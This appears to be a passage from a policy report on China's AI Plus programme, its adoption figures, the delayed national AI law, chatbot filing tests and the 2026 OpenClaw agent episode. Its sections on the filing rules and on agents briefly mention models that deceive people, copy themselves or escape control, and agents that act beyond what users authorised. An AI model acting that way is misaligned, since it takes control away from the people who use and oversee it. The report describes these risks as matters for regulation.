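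The manufacturing plan goes further on safety. The CAC, which runs the filing system, is among the eight agencies behind it. The agencies promise to write standards for evaluating industrial AI and responding to emergencies, build an early-warning system, and draw up guidelines for reporting and sharing risk information. An appendix advises companies to try models in real production conditions, test them regularly for hallucinations and robustness, and filter their inputs and outputs. It also suggests tracking how often a model misses a fault or raises a false alarm.

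However, the appendix sets no acceptable rate of missed faults, and it only "encourages" the regular tests for hallucinations and robustness. Its wording is firmer where it refers companies to existing law, such as the Data Security Law. The agencies also support local authorities in exploring "flexible governance mechanisms", which could mean adapting rules to each factory or enforcing them less strictly. The paragraph listing the 2027 targets ends with a promise to "comprehensively enhance safety and security governance capabilities" but gives no way to measure this.

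The lack of a numerical safety target matters under call-and-response because officials get credit for what they can report, and a provincial official can more easily report 40 new industrial agents than report that nothing went wrong. A number alone would not make safety a priority, since a target of 100 safety standards might produce 100 useless documents. MIIT could easily have made a safety test a condition for joining the 1,000 benchmark enterprises, but it set no conditions for them.

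### The five-year plan and the pilot bases

The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's main national programme for 2026 to 2030, calls for the "full implementation" of AI Plus, according to People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026). The People's Daily's *人工智能赋能千行百业* (2026) quotes a passage on the "revolutionary leap" in productive forces expected from AI. Separate five-year plans for green industry, recycling and transport services then set tasks for AI in each field. In November 2026 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council stressed AI Plus again in a joint document on productivity, so officials could be confident that they were still expected to carry it out.

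Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of the NDRC department in charge of innovation, said on 3 November that the NDRC would work on "points", "lines" and a "surface" over these five years, according to Yicai's *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026). The points are single uses of AI, beginning with dangerous, dirty or exhausting jobs such as mining, working at heights and disaster rescue. The lines are whole industries, which need shared data, computing power and standards. The surface is the policy system, including more detailed sector plans and a guide to classifying uses of AI, which the NDRC has yet to write.

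Choosing dangerous jobs first is good for workers if the machines are reliable. Wang also said China would strengthen AI regulation during the period. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) mentions the regulation in half a sentence and gives no target or date.

China has set up more than 30 national pilot bases, the shared facilities that AI Plus promised. Each base gives developers access to real working conditions, checks whether their products work, and turns the results into standards that other companies can follow. The computer company Inspur is building one in Jinan for industrial software, which often works poorly in real factories. It plans 20 demonstration projects, and its technical head wants Chinese software to go from "usable" to "easy to use and intelligent".

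The NDRC and the state media say the bases are meant to make adoption cheaper and easier, and neither describes any power to keep an unsafe product off the market. The bases could still be a natural place to test for safety, since faults can be found there before a product reaches a hospital or a mine. Checking that a product works will catch some dangerous faults anyway.

### What the 80 percent figure measures

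In November 2026 the NDRC's data put the overall penetration rate of AI in China's key industries above 80 percent. Chinese media repeated the figure for weeks. Xinhua, the People's Daily and the Economic Information Daily's *从“用得上”到“用得好” “人工智能+”加速规模化落地* (2026) all printed it without a definition. It could refer to the share of companies that use any AI, the share of large companies that do, or an average weighted by output. It is also unclear which industries count as "key". The People's Daily places the figure beside a count of more than 1,000 uses of AI in 20 industries, including steel, cars and medicines, so those 20 may be the key industries.

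Other official figures are much lower. A National Bureau of Statistics spokesman said on 19 October that the adoption rate of AI in key uses among larger manufacturers had passed one third, according to *国家统计局：规模以上制造业人工智能技术重点场景应用普及率超过了1/3* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网. The Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026) gives 34.2 percent for the first half of the year. It also quotes Li Shupin, a researcher at a state institute for the electronics industry, as saying that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers used AI and that 10.6 percent used large models. These sources are separate from the agency in charge of AI Plus, though not independent of the Chinese state, and they specify which companies their figures cover.

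The figures may all be correct. The NDRC's key industries may include banking and logistics, where AI spread early, and leave out industries that hardly use it. The NDRC may also count any company with a single AI tool. If 800 of 1,000 factories each use AI in just one of ten production steps, the penetration rate is 80 percent by factory but 8 percent by step, because AI is used in 800 of the 10,000 steps.

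Now suppose that 100 of the 800 factories extend AI to five steps each. The total rises to 1,200 steps, or 12 percent. AI does 50 percent more work than before, but the share of factories that use it is still 80 percent.

China's factories seem closer to the first case than to full automation. PolicyCN's *Beijing's special action to promote 'Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing'* observes that state-owned companies and industry leaders dominate adoption, and that they favour using AI for single steps, such as visual inspection, over changing a whole process. The best factories are far ahead of the rest. Li said AI had reached more than 70 percent of business activities in the most advanced grade of smart factory. In October, China had only about 500 factories in the "excellent" grade, compared with more than 56,000 in the basic grade.

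The gap between 30 percent for AI and 10.6 percent for large models implies that many manufacturers rely on older systems, such as cameras that detect scratches. When such a camera fails, a bad part gets through, a problem factories have long experience of handling. A large model that schedules production or adjusts a furnace can fail in less familiar ways. So the 80 percent figure is a poor guide to how far China has exposed itself to these newer risks.

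Chinese officials and statisticians know that the measurements are weak. In *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, Zhu, Geng and He (2026) told an international statistics conference of an "urgent need" for a monitoring system with a clear scope and indicators. MIIT put a set of measures for AI use on its own list of tasks. A year before the NDRC's announcement, an engineer at CAICT, the state think tank, explained in an interview in China Daily's *AI integration improving productivity across sectors* (2025) why penetration differed so much between sectors, a difference that an overall rate conceals. The statistics bureau has begun to ask companies directly. Wei (2026) describes a survey of 200 manufacturers in Hefei that covered obstacles to adoption as well as successes.

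More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by mid-2026. Neither this figure nor the NDRC's shows whether China will meet its 70 percent target for 2027, because that target covers smart devices and agents.

### Whether AI Plus will work

Sheehan laid out the cases for and against the plan in September 2025 and was pessimistic overall, mainly because local governments could not afford to buy experimental software. They used to pay for this kind of campaign, but their income from selling land had collapsed. He cited figures from the research firm Rhodium Group that put fiscal revenue at about 19 percent of GDP in 2025, down from about 25 percent ten years before. Some authorities had stopped paying staff and contractors, or invented fines to raise cash.

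Private funding for Chinese AI companies did not fill the gap, falling from a peak of about $25 billion in 974 deals in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024. Sheehan attributes part of the fall to broken trust, since many investors had lost money because of abrupt policy changes between 2018 and 2023.

The technology is also harder to spread than the internet was. Under Internet Plus, a nail salon could take orders and payments through an app within days. Fitting a model into a steelworks takes rare skills and months of work, and the state-owned companies that respond most readily to the Party aren't known for technical talent or speed. Sheehan cited ChinAI, which described the rush by state bodies to adopt the Chinese model DeepSeek in early 2025 as "shallow, narrow, and slow". Singer adds in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that cities may waste money by copying each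 other's projects. MIIT shares this worry, and its manufacturing plan warns against "rat race" competition.

Each point has a good reply. The cash shortage is milder in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, where most of the useful experiments will happen, and other regions can copy what works. Investment fell during an unusual run of bad years that included the pandemic lockdowns and the crackdown on technology companies. Integration is hard in every country, and China has factories, hardware suppliers and robot makers close together. Sheehan himself thinks that China has spread new technology very well for 20 years. If it does so again, he expects the reasons to be economic recovery, cheaper technology and stubborn entrepreneurs rather than AI Plus.

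The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. The People's Daily reports that investment in the first ten months rose 59.6 percent from a year earlier in electronic circuit manufacturing and 20.5 percent in information services. Investment in computing is clearly growing, but this is spending on plant and equipment, largely to supply AI. It doesn't show that venture funding has recovered or that ordinary companies are paying to use AI. In December, experts in the Economic Daily were still asking for patient capital, and the newspaper reported that doubtful returns were holding smaller companies back.

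State media report impressive results at some individual sites. At an asphalt plant in Shandong, an AI model now tunes the equipment, and operators intervene by hand over 80 percent less often, according to People's Daily Online. At a lithium mine in the Kunlun Mountains, one team oversees more than 50 driverless trucks from a control room. These cases show what is possible, but state media select them because they went well, so they are not evidence of typical results.

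Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, said in China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) that the main obstacles in factories were strict requirements for data and reliability, varied production conditions, and cost, rather than the models themselves. Yang also expected AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure. Yang's account of the obstacles agrees with Sheehan's point about integration, which has held up better than his point about investment. Sheehan also expected a plan of this kind to have most of its effect within about two years, and more than half of that time has passed.

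### What a shortfall would show about safety

If AI Plus falls short, fewer AI systems will run China's grids and factories, and fewer people will be exposed to their failures. But lower adoption would not show that Beijing had put safety first. The adoption rate falls by the same amount whether a city cancels an AI diagnosis project because it has run out of money or because a regulator found that the software missed tumours. Only the second reason would be evidence that safety took priority.

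The penetration rate is an especially poor measure of caution. In the example of the 1,000 factories, officials could require a safety test before any factory extends AI beyond its first production step. That would be a serious restraint, but the rate would stay at 80 percent. Detecting it would require figures on how many production steps use AI, or a record of projects that officials refused or delayed.

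Yang's remark about reliability is harder to classify. A factory owner who rejects a model because it makes too many mistakes is being careful, and the workers may be safer as a result. But the owner's first concern is output, and owners will be least careful where a failure hurts someone else.

Official appeals for restraint also tend to be about waste. Zhu Keli, an economist whom state media often quote on AI Plus, says that mines, energy companies, factories and logistics firms should lead, while schools, hospitals and government offices should move steadily and not rush. Zhu warns in the Economic Information Daily that people will value concepts over practical results. The advice would still reduce harm if hospitals followed it.

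Chinese authorities can suspend popular AI services at short notice. Singer recalls that in 2025 technology companies had to switch off some AI functions nationwide during the four days of the university entrance exam to prevent cheating.

Singer worries less that AI Plus will fail than that it will succeed too well and disrupt society faster than the state can respond. Such disruption would test Beijing's priorities better than a shortfall would, because officials would have to slow down a programme that was working.

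## The postponed national AI law and the binding rules made in its place

China has no general AI law, so officials who wanted to slow down a successful AI Plus would have to use a patchwork of rules. A law seemed to be on its way in 2023, but the government later dropped the bill from its plans, brought the idea back under a vaguer name, and has promised several times to speed it up. Meanwhile, the CAC and other agencies have written narrower rules that bind companies.

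### The AI law in the official plans

The State Council publishes a yearly plan listing the bills it intends to send to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. The NPC's Standing Committee, which passes most laws, publishes its own yearly plan listing the bills it expects to review. Both plans have a lower tier of "preparatory" projects, which officials are still researching or drafting and need not finish that year.

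The State Council's 2023 plan (国务院, 2023) named 17 bills for submission and 34 in preparation, with the "Artificial Intelligence Law" among the 34. Feng (2023), in *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, made the law sound closer, reporting that the Standing Committee was expected to review the draft and then put it to a vote. That September, the Standing Committee published its own plan for the years to 2028, and none of the 130 projects was an AI law. The plan only leaves room for legislation on the "healthy development" of AI at an "appropriate time", as translated by NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature. Such plans are guidelines, and the Standing Committee often adds to them.

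The State Council's 2024 plan again listed the bill as a preparatory project (Geopolitechs, 2024). Akin Gump overstated the bill's status in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), telling clients that the government would submit it that year.

The State Council's General Office (国务院办公厅, 2025) dropped the AI law from its 2025 legislative plan, listing it neither among the 16 bills for submission nor among the 25 in preparation. The plan promised only to advance legislative work for the "healthy development" of AI, at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture. The Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2025) put a similar phrase in its preparatory tier, beside tax and online offences. The State Council's plan dates from May, three months before AI Plus repeated the phrase, so AI Plus did not cause the demotion.

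The wording grew stronger in 2026, when the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on AI, along with laws on data, computing power and algorithms. However, the Standing Committee (全国人大常委会, 2026) left AI in its preparatory tier, to review "as circumstances allow", behind 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions and 19 due for a first reading. The NDRC said in July that it would speed up the AI Law, and on 3 November NDRC official Wang Ruomeng spoke of "basic and comprehensive" legislation that would form the main framework of the legal system for AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remark and noted that China still had no dedicated national law on AI.

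Three days later the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. It also passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), which mentions no domestic AI law.

### Reasons for the delay

The plans are lists and give no reasons. The fullest official explanation came in a July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu, who heads a research office in the NPC body that helps draft laws. Geopolitechs, which recorded the speech, notes that officials at this level need approval to speak at such events, so Wang was in effect speaking for the institution.

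Wang said that the risks of early AI were real but should not be exaggerated, because too much concern for safety could make China lose its competitive position. Wang repeated the old Party saying that equates failing to develop with insecurity, and cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of each self-propelled vehicle and which many people blame for holding back the British car industry. The alternative to a general law was to regulate in stages. Courts and officials would first extend existing law to new problems, such as the use of copyrighted works in training. Local governments or the State Council would regulate particular uses, as they had with connected cars, and "small, fast, and nimble" rules would fill urgent gaps. Geopolitechs concluded that a general law was at least two or three years away, which has proved right so far.

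Legal scholars put more weight on legislators' limited understanding of AI. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told Legal Daily (*我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议*, 2026) that the right time for a general law depends on how well legislators understand the technology, its uses in industry and the existing rules. Industries differ so much that a law covering all of them might contain little but vague principles. Court cases and local experiments can provide better material for a later law. Dai Xin of Peking University said China could also reuse tools it had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce.

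A cautious government could also accept Zhi's argument, since a bad law can make the wrong protections hard to change. Wang puts development first, treating lost growth as the main danger of regulating too early. Even the law's supporters in government present it as a way to promote growth. Justice Minister He Rong described the planned legislation as a means of fostering innovation, according to Xinhua's *Minister* (2026), and a deputy listed it under technological progress at a State Council press conference in May. Zhi wants the law to remove barriers to AI and excuse honest mistakes. However, a State Council meeting on 29 June called for rules on testing and certification and for safety supervision graded by risk, which a general law could provide.

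The delay has set back AI safety. Scholars have published several unofficial drafts of the law, beginning with the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). According to Akin Gump's summary, the second version would have required a licence for any AI on a "negative list" and simple registration for everything else. Officials could then have required licences for the most dangerous systems, whether or not those systems interacted with the public.

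Without a general law, the checks rest mostly on departmental rules, which rank below laws and State Council regulations. Ministries can set only small fines in these rules and cannot formally use them to create a licence. Zhi therefore wants to move filing and security assessment into higher-ranking law when the time is right. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) repeats this proposal.

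A general law might not focus on extreme risks, though. Fu, Chang and Su (September 2026) argued in *智能之治* that it should treat ideological security and common prosperity as goals throughout.

### How a public chatbot gets approved

The main binding rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. They require providers of generative AI services with "public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. Regulators apply that phrase to most public chatbots.

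The developer begins by checking its training data. Under the technical requirements that TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, published in early 2024, it must reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or harmful. Staff must then read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

Next the developer tests the model's answers. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank of at least 2,000 that it must maintain, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics.

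The developer sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, together with its test questions, list of blocked keywords, user agreement and instructions for data labelers. Officials there review the documents and test the model themselves. If they are satisfied, they pass the file to the central CAC, which makes the final decision. A successful service receives a filing number that it must display. Companies that build an app on a model that has already passed usually go through a simpler local registration.

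The authority can reject a "filing", although the word suggests only notification. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German research institute MERICS, calls the system a "de-facto licensing regime". The CAC approved Baidu's ERNIE Bot and ten other models in August 2023, and by the end of 2024 it had counted 302 approved services. MERICS took the first approvals as a sign that censorship did not make it impossible to release a chatbot.

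### From the April 2023 draft to the final rules

The CAC published a draft of the rules in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version three months later. The differences between them bear directly on whether growth takes priority over safety.

| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pass a security assessment | Any provider of generative AI to the public | Only providers whose services could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
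| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the public in China has no access |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
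| Unacceptable output | Retrain the model or take similar steps within three months to stop it recurring | Stop it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline for the correction |
| Users' identity | Provider must check real names | No such clause |
| Overreliance and addiction | Protect all users | Protect minors |
| Fines where no other law applies | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None; warnings, orders to correct and suspension remain |
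| Political content | Must reflect core socialist values; no subversion or separatism | Must uphold core socialist values; essentially the same prohibitions |

Some of these changes relaxed duties that nobody could have met. A language model produces likely text, and no developer in 2023 could guarantee the truth of all its output or of billions of pages of training data. When every company breaks a rule, officials can punish whichever ones they like, so replacing the guarantee with a duty to improve arguably made the law better. Dropping the fine also matters little, because 100,000 yuan is trivial for a company like Baidu and the power to suspend a service is a much stronger threat.

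Other changes removed protections that were feasible. Developers could have retrained or filtered a model within three months, and adults can become dependent on chatbots too. The narrower trigger for security assessment also exempts services offered to the public that are unlikely to affect public opinion, even if they might cause other harm. The real-name clause is a mixed case, because dropping it made anonymous use slightly easier but left the Cybersecurity Law's identity checks in place.

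The agencies also added clauses on growth, which give development and security equal weight, promise "inclusive and prudent" supervision, and encourage companies to share computing power and public data. The NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry co-signed the final rules, whereas the CAC had published the draft alone. This looks like a bargain in which the economic agencies obtained lighter duties for companies and the CAC kept its control of political speech. The drafting history is private, so this is an inference from the text, but it is otherwise hard to explain why the provisions on accuracy, deadlines and fines all became softer while the political clause hardly changed.

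### Labels and the Cybersecurity Law

The CAC and three other agencies issued labelling rules in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September, within a week of AI Plus's publication. AI services must mark the text, images, audio and video they generate with a noticeable label, such as words on a picture or a spoken notice in a recording. They must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service. A mandatory national standard sets the technical details.

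Social media platforms must check content for the hidden label. If they find one, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none but the user says that AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they find only technical traces of AI generation, they mark it as suspected AI-generated content. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels. A user may ask for a file without the visible label, but the service must first explain the user's duties and then keep a record for at least six months.

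The labelling requirement is a real burden on companies, and the agencies imposed it while the State Council was promoting the wide use of AI. Labels can help people recognise fraud and faked videos, and they also help the authorities trace who made the content.

The Standing Committee next revised the Cybersecurity Law. It had listed the revision for first reading in 2025, adopted it that October, and put it into force on 1 January 2026. Under a new Article 20, the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, strengthens the monitoring and assessment of risks, and promotes the use of AI. The article matters because it put AI safety into a national law for the first time. But Zhi's claim that it gives a firm legal basis for trustworthy and controllable AI is generous, because the article sets out what the state will do and requires nothing of developers.

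The revised fines in the Cybersecurity Law may affect companies more. The maximum is now 10 million yuan, for the most serious breaches of network security or failures to stop prohibited content. These fines can also apply to chatbot providers, because the rules on generative AI refer many violations to that law.

### Which harms the rules address

In a commentary on Chinese and American regulation, Caixin Global says these tools are effective against malicious use and technical failures but less developed for wider social harms such as lost jobs. Separate rules on AI companions cover emotional dependence. Caixin's judgement on malicious use seems right for fraud, fake images and illegal content, which officials can recognise, but is too favourable for catastrophic misuse.

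The 31 risks in the filing tests fall into five groups: political and other prohibited content, discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal rights, and unreliability in sensitive services such as medicine. A question about making a bomb would fit under violence or terrorism, but the list has no separate category for loss of control, large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons. In its 2024 requirements, TC260 advised developers to pay attention to longer-term risks, including models that deceive people or copy themselves and the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test or pass mark for these risks.

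The pass mark for ordinary questions would be too lenient for questions about making pathogens, because a model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. That may be tolerable for rude or inaccurate answers, which an operator can filter later, but a single complete recipe for a pathogen could be enough to cause a disaster.

The rules also apply too late for some dangers, because they cover only services that companies offer to the public in China. A developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only for its own research does not have to file it, although the model might escape control or copy itself during that work. The same exemption covers a factory's internal system, so many of the industrial uses that AI Plus promotes fall under sector rules and voluntary guidance instead.

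### Do the checks support the reversal claim?

China requires official approval before a public chatbot is released, which is important evidence for the view that it now leads on safety. Caixin Global notes that the US federal government relies on voluntary cooperation and deliberately avoids mandatory filing or licensing. California and New York, however, have binding rules for developers of frontier models. The CAC also held back most language models for months in 2023, when Chinese companies urgently wanted to compete with ChatGPT. If restraint is measured by whether adoption slowed, this delay is the clearest example of it in China's record.

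On the opposing reading, the CAC was mainly protecting political control and relaxed the process once the economic cost became clear. The draft and final texts support this, as does the CAC's later move to a simpler procedure. The protections it loosened were mostly those against false information, poor data and overuse, and it kept the political prohibitions.

The second reading explains more of the evidence, but the checks still have some value. The CAC now has staff who test models before release, a legal way to block them, and companies used to submitting their results. It could add questions about biological weapons to its test bank far more easily than a government without such a system could build one. China therefore has a better claim to lead in building a regulatory system than in protecting against catastrophic risk. Its claim on protection would be stronger if the CAC started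 refusing to approve models because they had dangerous abilities.

### Why the rules tighten and loosen

Two accounts try to explain the pattern. Angela Huyue Zhang, who also described "trigger-based regulation", gives the first in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Zhang argues that foreign observers notice how restrictive Chinese AI rules look but miss how leniently officials apply them. The government makes AI policy but also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has strong reasons to let them grow. The rules serve partly to signal to investors, courts and local officials that the industry has the state's support, and Zhang thinks they offer the public little protection. Leniency may give Chinese companies a temporary advantage, but the law could fall so far behind that an AI accident or even a disaster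 occurs before regulators act.

Zhang's account fits the growth clauses in the 2023 rules and the way ministers present the unfinished AI law. The outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, as quoted by Fu, Chang and Su, also supports it by calling for exploring "trigger-based" supervision and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules. The account works less well for political speech, where the CAC checks models in advance instead of waiting for a scandal.

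*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how policy has changed with the leaders' confidence in China's technology and economy. After 2017, officials let AI companies expand with few limits. From about 2020, when China seemed strong, they cracked down on technology companies and wrote the first rules on algorithms and deepfakes. Then ChatGPT showed that China was behind, American export controls cut off advanced chips, and the economy weakened. In response, officials softened the draft rules on generative AI and approved models faster.

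The success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 restored some of that confidence, but the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan speak of a crossroads because they think these conditions pull policy in opposite directions. Their account fits the events of 2025, which brought both the labelling rules and AI Plus. But it is hard to disprove, because it can explain tighter regulation as a result of technological confidence and looser regulation as a result of economic worry.

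The two accounts imply different outcomes for the AI law. If officials tighten control when they are confident in China's AI industry, a stronger industry should make a strict law more likely, and the firmer promises of 2026 may be an early sign of this. If Zhang is right, officials may well pass a law mainly to advertise their support for AI, and add strict duties only after something goes badly wrong.

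## AI agents, AI companions and jobs

Within a year of publishing the AI Plus plan, Chinese authorities had limited three uses of AI that it encourages: agents that carry out tasks, companions that offer emotional comfort, and systems that take over people's work. State institutions restricted one agent within weeks of its becoming a craze. Rules on companions took effect more than six months after they were drafted. Workers who lost their jobs to AI had to bring cases themselves. These disputes are better evidence of China's priorities than the plan's wording, because in each one somebody with authority objected to a use of AI that others wanted.

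### The rush to OpenClaw in March 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent built by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer. Users send it instructions through a chat app such as WeChat, and it uses a large language model to carry out the tasks on their computers. Its logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users speak of "raising a lobster". Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 1,000 people, including students, retirees and office workers, queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen on a Friday afternoon in March to have the company's engineers install it. By then, the main Chinese cloud companies had released their own versions, and a small trade had developed in helping people set it up.

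District governments quickly joined in. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, released a ten-point draft on 7 March, according to Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026). The draft, Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, cites AI Plus in its opening sentence. The district proposed vouchers for OpenClaw "digital employees" worth up to 40 percent of a project's cost, capped at 2 million yuan per company a year. It also proposed free installation, a 30 percent subsidy on ready-to-use "lobster boxes", and three months of free computing power for new "one-person companies", in which a single founder leaves much of the work to AI.

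Wuxi High-Tech Zone followed with 12 measures on 9 March (Cang, 2026, *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project*). Xinhua's round-up of the local drafts also includes Changshu and Hefei.

| District | Date of draft | Largest sums offered | Conditions on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang, Shenzhen | 7 March | 10 million yuan in equity investment; 4 million for a demonstration project | None |
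| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | 9 March | 5 million yuan for advances in robots and smart inspection | Certified compatibility with Chinese systems; minimum permissions; no access to sensitive data folders; regular attack drills |
| Changshu | By 11 March | 6 million yuan for selected one-person companies; 3 million for platforms that install OpenClaw | Support for a service that certifies the security of add-ons |
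| Hefei High-Tech Zone | By 11 March | 10 million yuan | None in Xinhua's summary |

Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts offering support packages within a week, including Xiaoshan in Hangzhou and Qixia in Nanjing. Cheng put the highest commitment at 20 million yuan for one recipient, but the largest amount in the descriptions of individual packages is 10 million. The packages were drafts for public comment, so these sums are offers rather than payments. Beijing and Shanghai made no such offers in that wave.

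Cheng thinks the districts, which used to compete on how many companies and staff they attracted, were starting to compete on how many agents they had running and how much computing power those agents used. If so, the incentive to report whatever can be counted, which shaped the sector plans, also influenced the districts.

### Warnings and restrictions

Longgang offered subsidies for OpenClaw when the software's weaknesses were already public. Regulators and state media had raised concerns about it over the previous month, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*.

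The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, explained the problem in a warning that GMT8 Press' *National Internet Emergency Response Center issues a security risk warning for OpenClaw* (2026) carried on 10 March. OpenClaw needs extensive permissions to work. It can read files and system settings, call outside services and install extensions, but its default security settings were weak. An attacker who found a flaw might therefore take over the whole computer. A CNCERT advisory, which Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on OpenClaw* dates to 12 March, also describes this danger.

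Caixin's *MIIT Warns of Security Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reported that on 11 March MIIT's platform for sharing information on software flaws published "six dos and six don'ts". It advised companies to run the agent on a separate part of their network, test it first, give it as few permissions as possible and keep full logs. It advised developers to run the agent in an isolated environment, refuse it administrator rights and have a person approve important operations. This is good engineering advice, and most of it would suit any agent, but users who ignored it faced no penalty from the platform.

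Government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Some had to report existing installations so that their superiors could check and perhaps remove them. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) adds that the ban covered personal phones for some employees. On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published guidance for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) noted that many installations were still directly exposed to the public internet.

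The first reports of the notices came only four days after Longgang's draft. That is very fast, but the notices came from employers protecting their own data, who needed no new law to keep a program off their computers. The notices probably reduced the use of OpenClaw inside banks and ministries, but they did not stop a shop owner in Shenzhen from installing it or Longgang from offering to pay for it.

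Even in government, officials objected only to uncontrolled agents. Futian, another Shenzhen district, introduced its own version that March, nicknamed "Government Lobster". It runs inside the government's external network and relies on existing cloud security, according to Shenzhen Government Online, which also reports demand from government departments across the country for the supplier's "digital employees".

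The episode only partly fits Zhang's theory that Chinese regulators wait for a visible problem before restraining a technology. Officials acted on a potential danger before any known disaster, but they acted firmly only where the state itself would have been the victim.

### The user's authority over an agent

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the NDRC and MIIT issued China's first national policy on agents, the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. It is the main national document on the risks of agents, and is also officially meant to get more people to use them. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed risks including leaks of private data, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour.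 The same official called the opinions a concrete measure for carrying out AI Plus, and cited the initiative's target of more than 70 percent penetration by 2027.

Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates all 38 points of the opinions. In point 6, the agencies want clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that an agent may make alone. Even when an agent decides alone, users keep "the right to know and the ultimate decision-making authority". An agent must never go beyond what the user has authorised.

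This is a sensible principle, and it addresses the central danger of a program like OpenClaw. But the agencies did not assign specific actions to the groups, so it is unclear whether an agent may pay a bill, delete a file or email a customer without asking. They also did not specify whether "ultimate" authority means approving an action beforehand or being able to reverse it afterwards. The difference hardly matters for a draft email, but a right to object afterwards may be useless when an agent has made a bank transfer or directs the flow of electricity.

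The term "user" is also ambiguous. When a bank uses an agent to assess loans, the user is presumably the bank, so point 6 protects the bank's authority over its software but does nothing for the applicant. The opinions encourage the use of agents in credit approval, medical diagnosis and the review of court evidence, where the person with the most to lose is often not the user.

Chinese legal scholars have proposed a more specific requirement in the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, the unofficial draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Providers would have to build in ways to withdraw an agent's authorisation and to end its operation, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. An inspector could check whether a product has those functions much more easily than whether a user has "ultimate" authority.

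Point 11 sorts agents by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the sector's own regulator will decide where agents may work, and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For uses they consider lower-risk, such as daily entertainment and office work, the agencies rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-discipline. Yet two months earlier, state employers had banned OpenClaw from office computers. A regulator could apply the stricter rules to a bank's office by treating it as part of a sensitive sector, but an ordinary company whose staff connect an agent to its accounts would apparently have to assess itself.

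The opinions set no penalties and no effective date, but they list 19 typical uses to develop, from factory scheduling and power dispatch to administrative approvals and "public opinion guidance". Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and attributes it partly to a belief among many Chinese experts that people can always stop an agent by limiting its computing power, credit or permissions. That belief may be right about what is technically possible, but the events of March raise doubts about it in practice, since thousands of people had rushed to give an agent wide permissions on machines they did not know how to secure.

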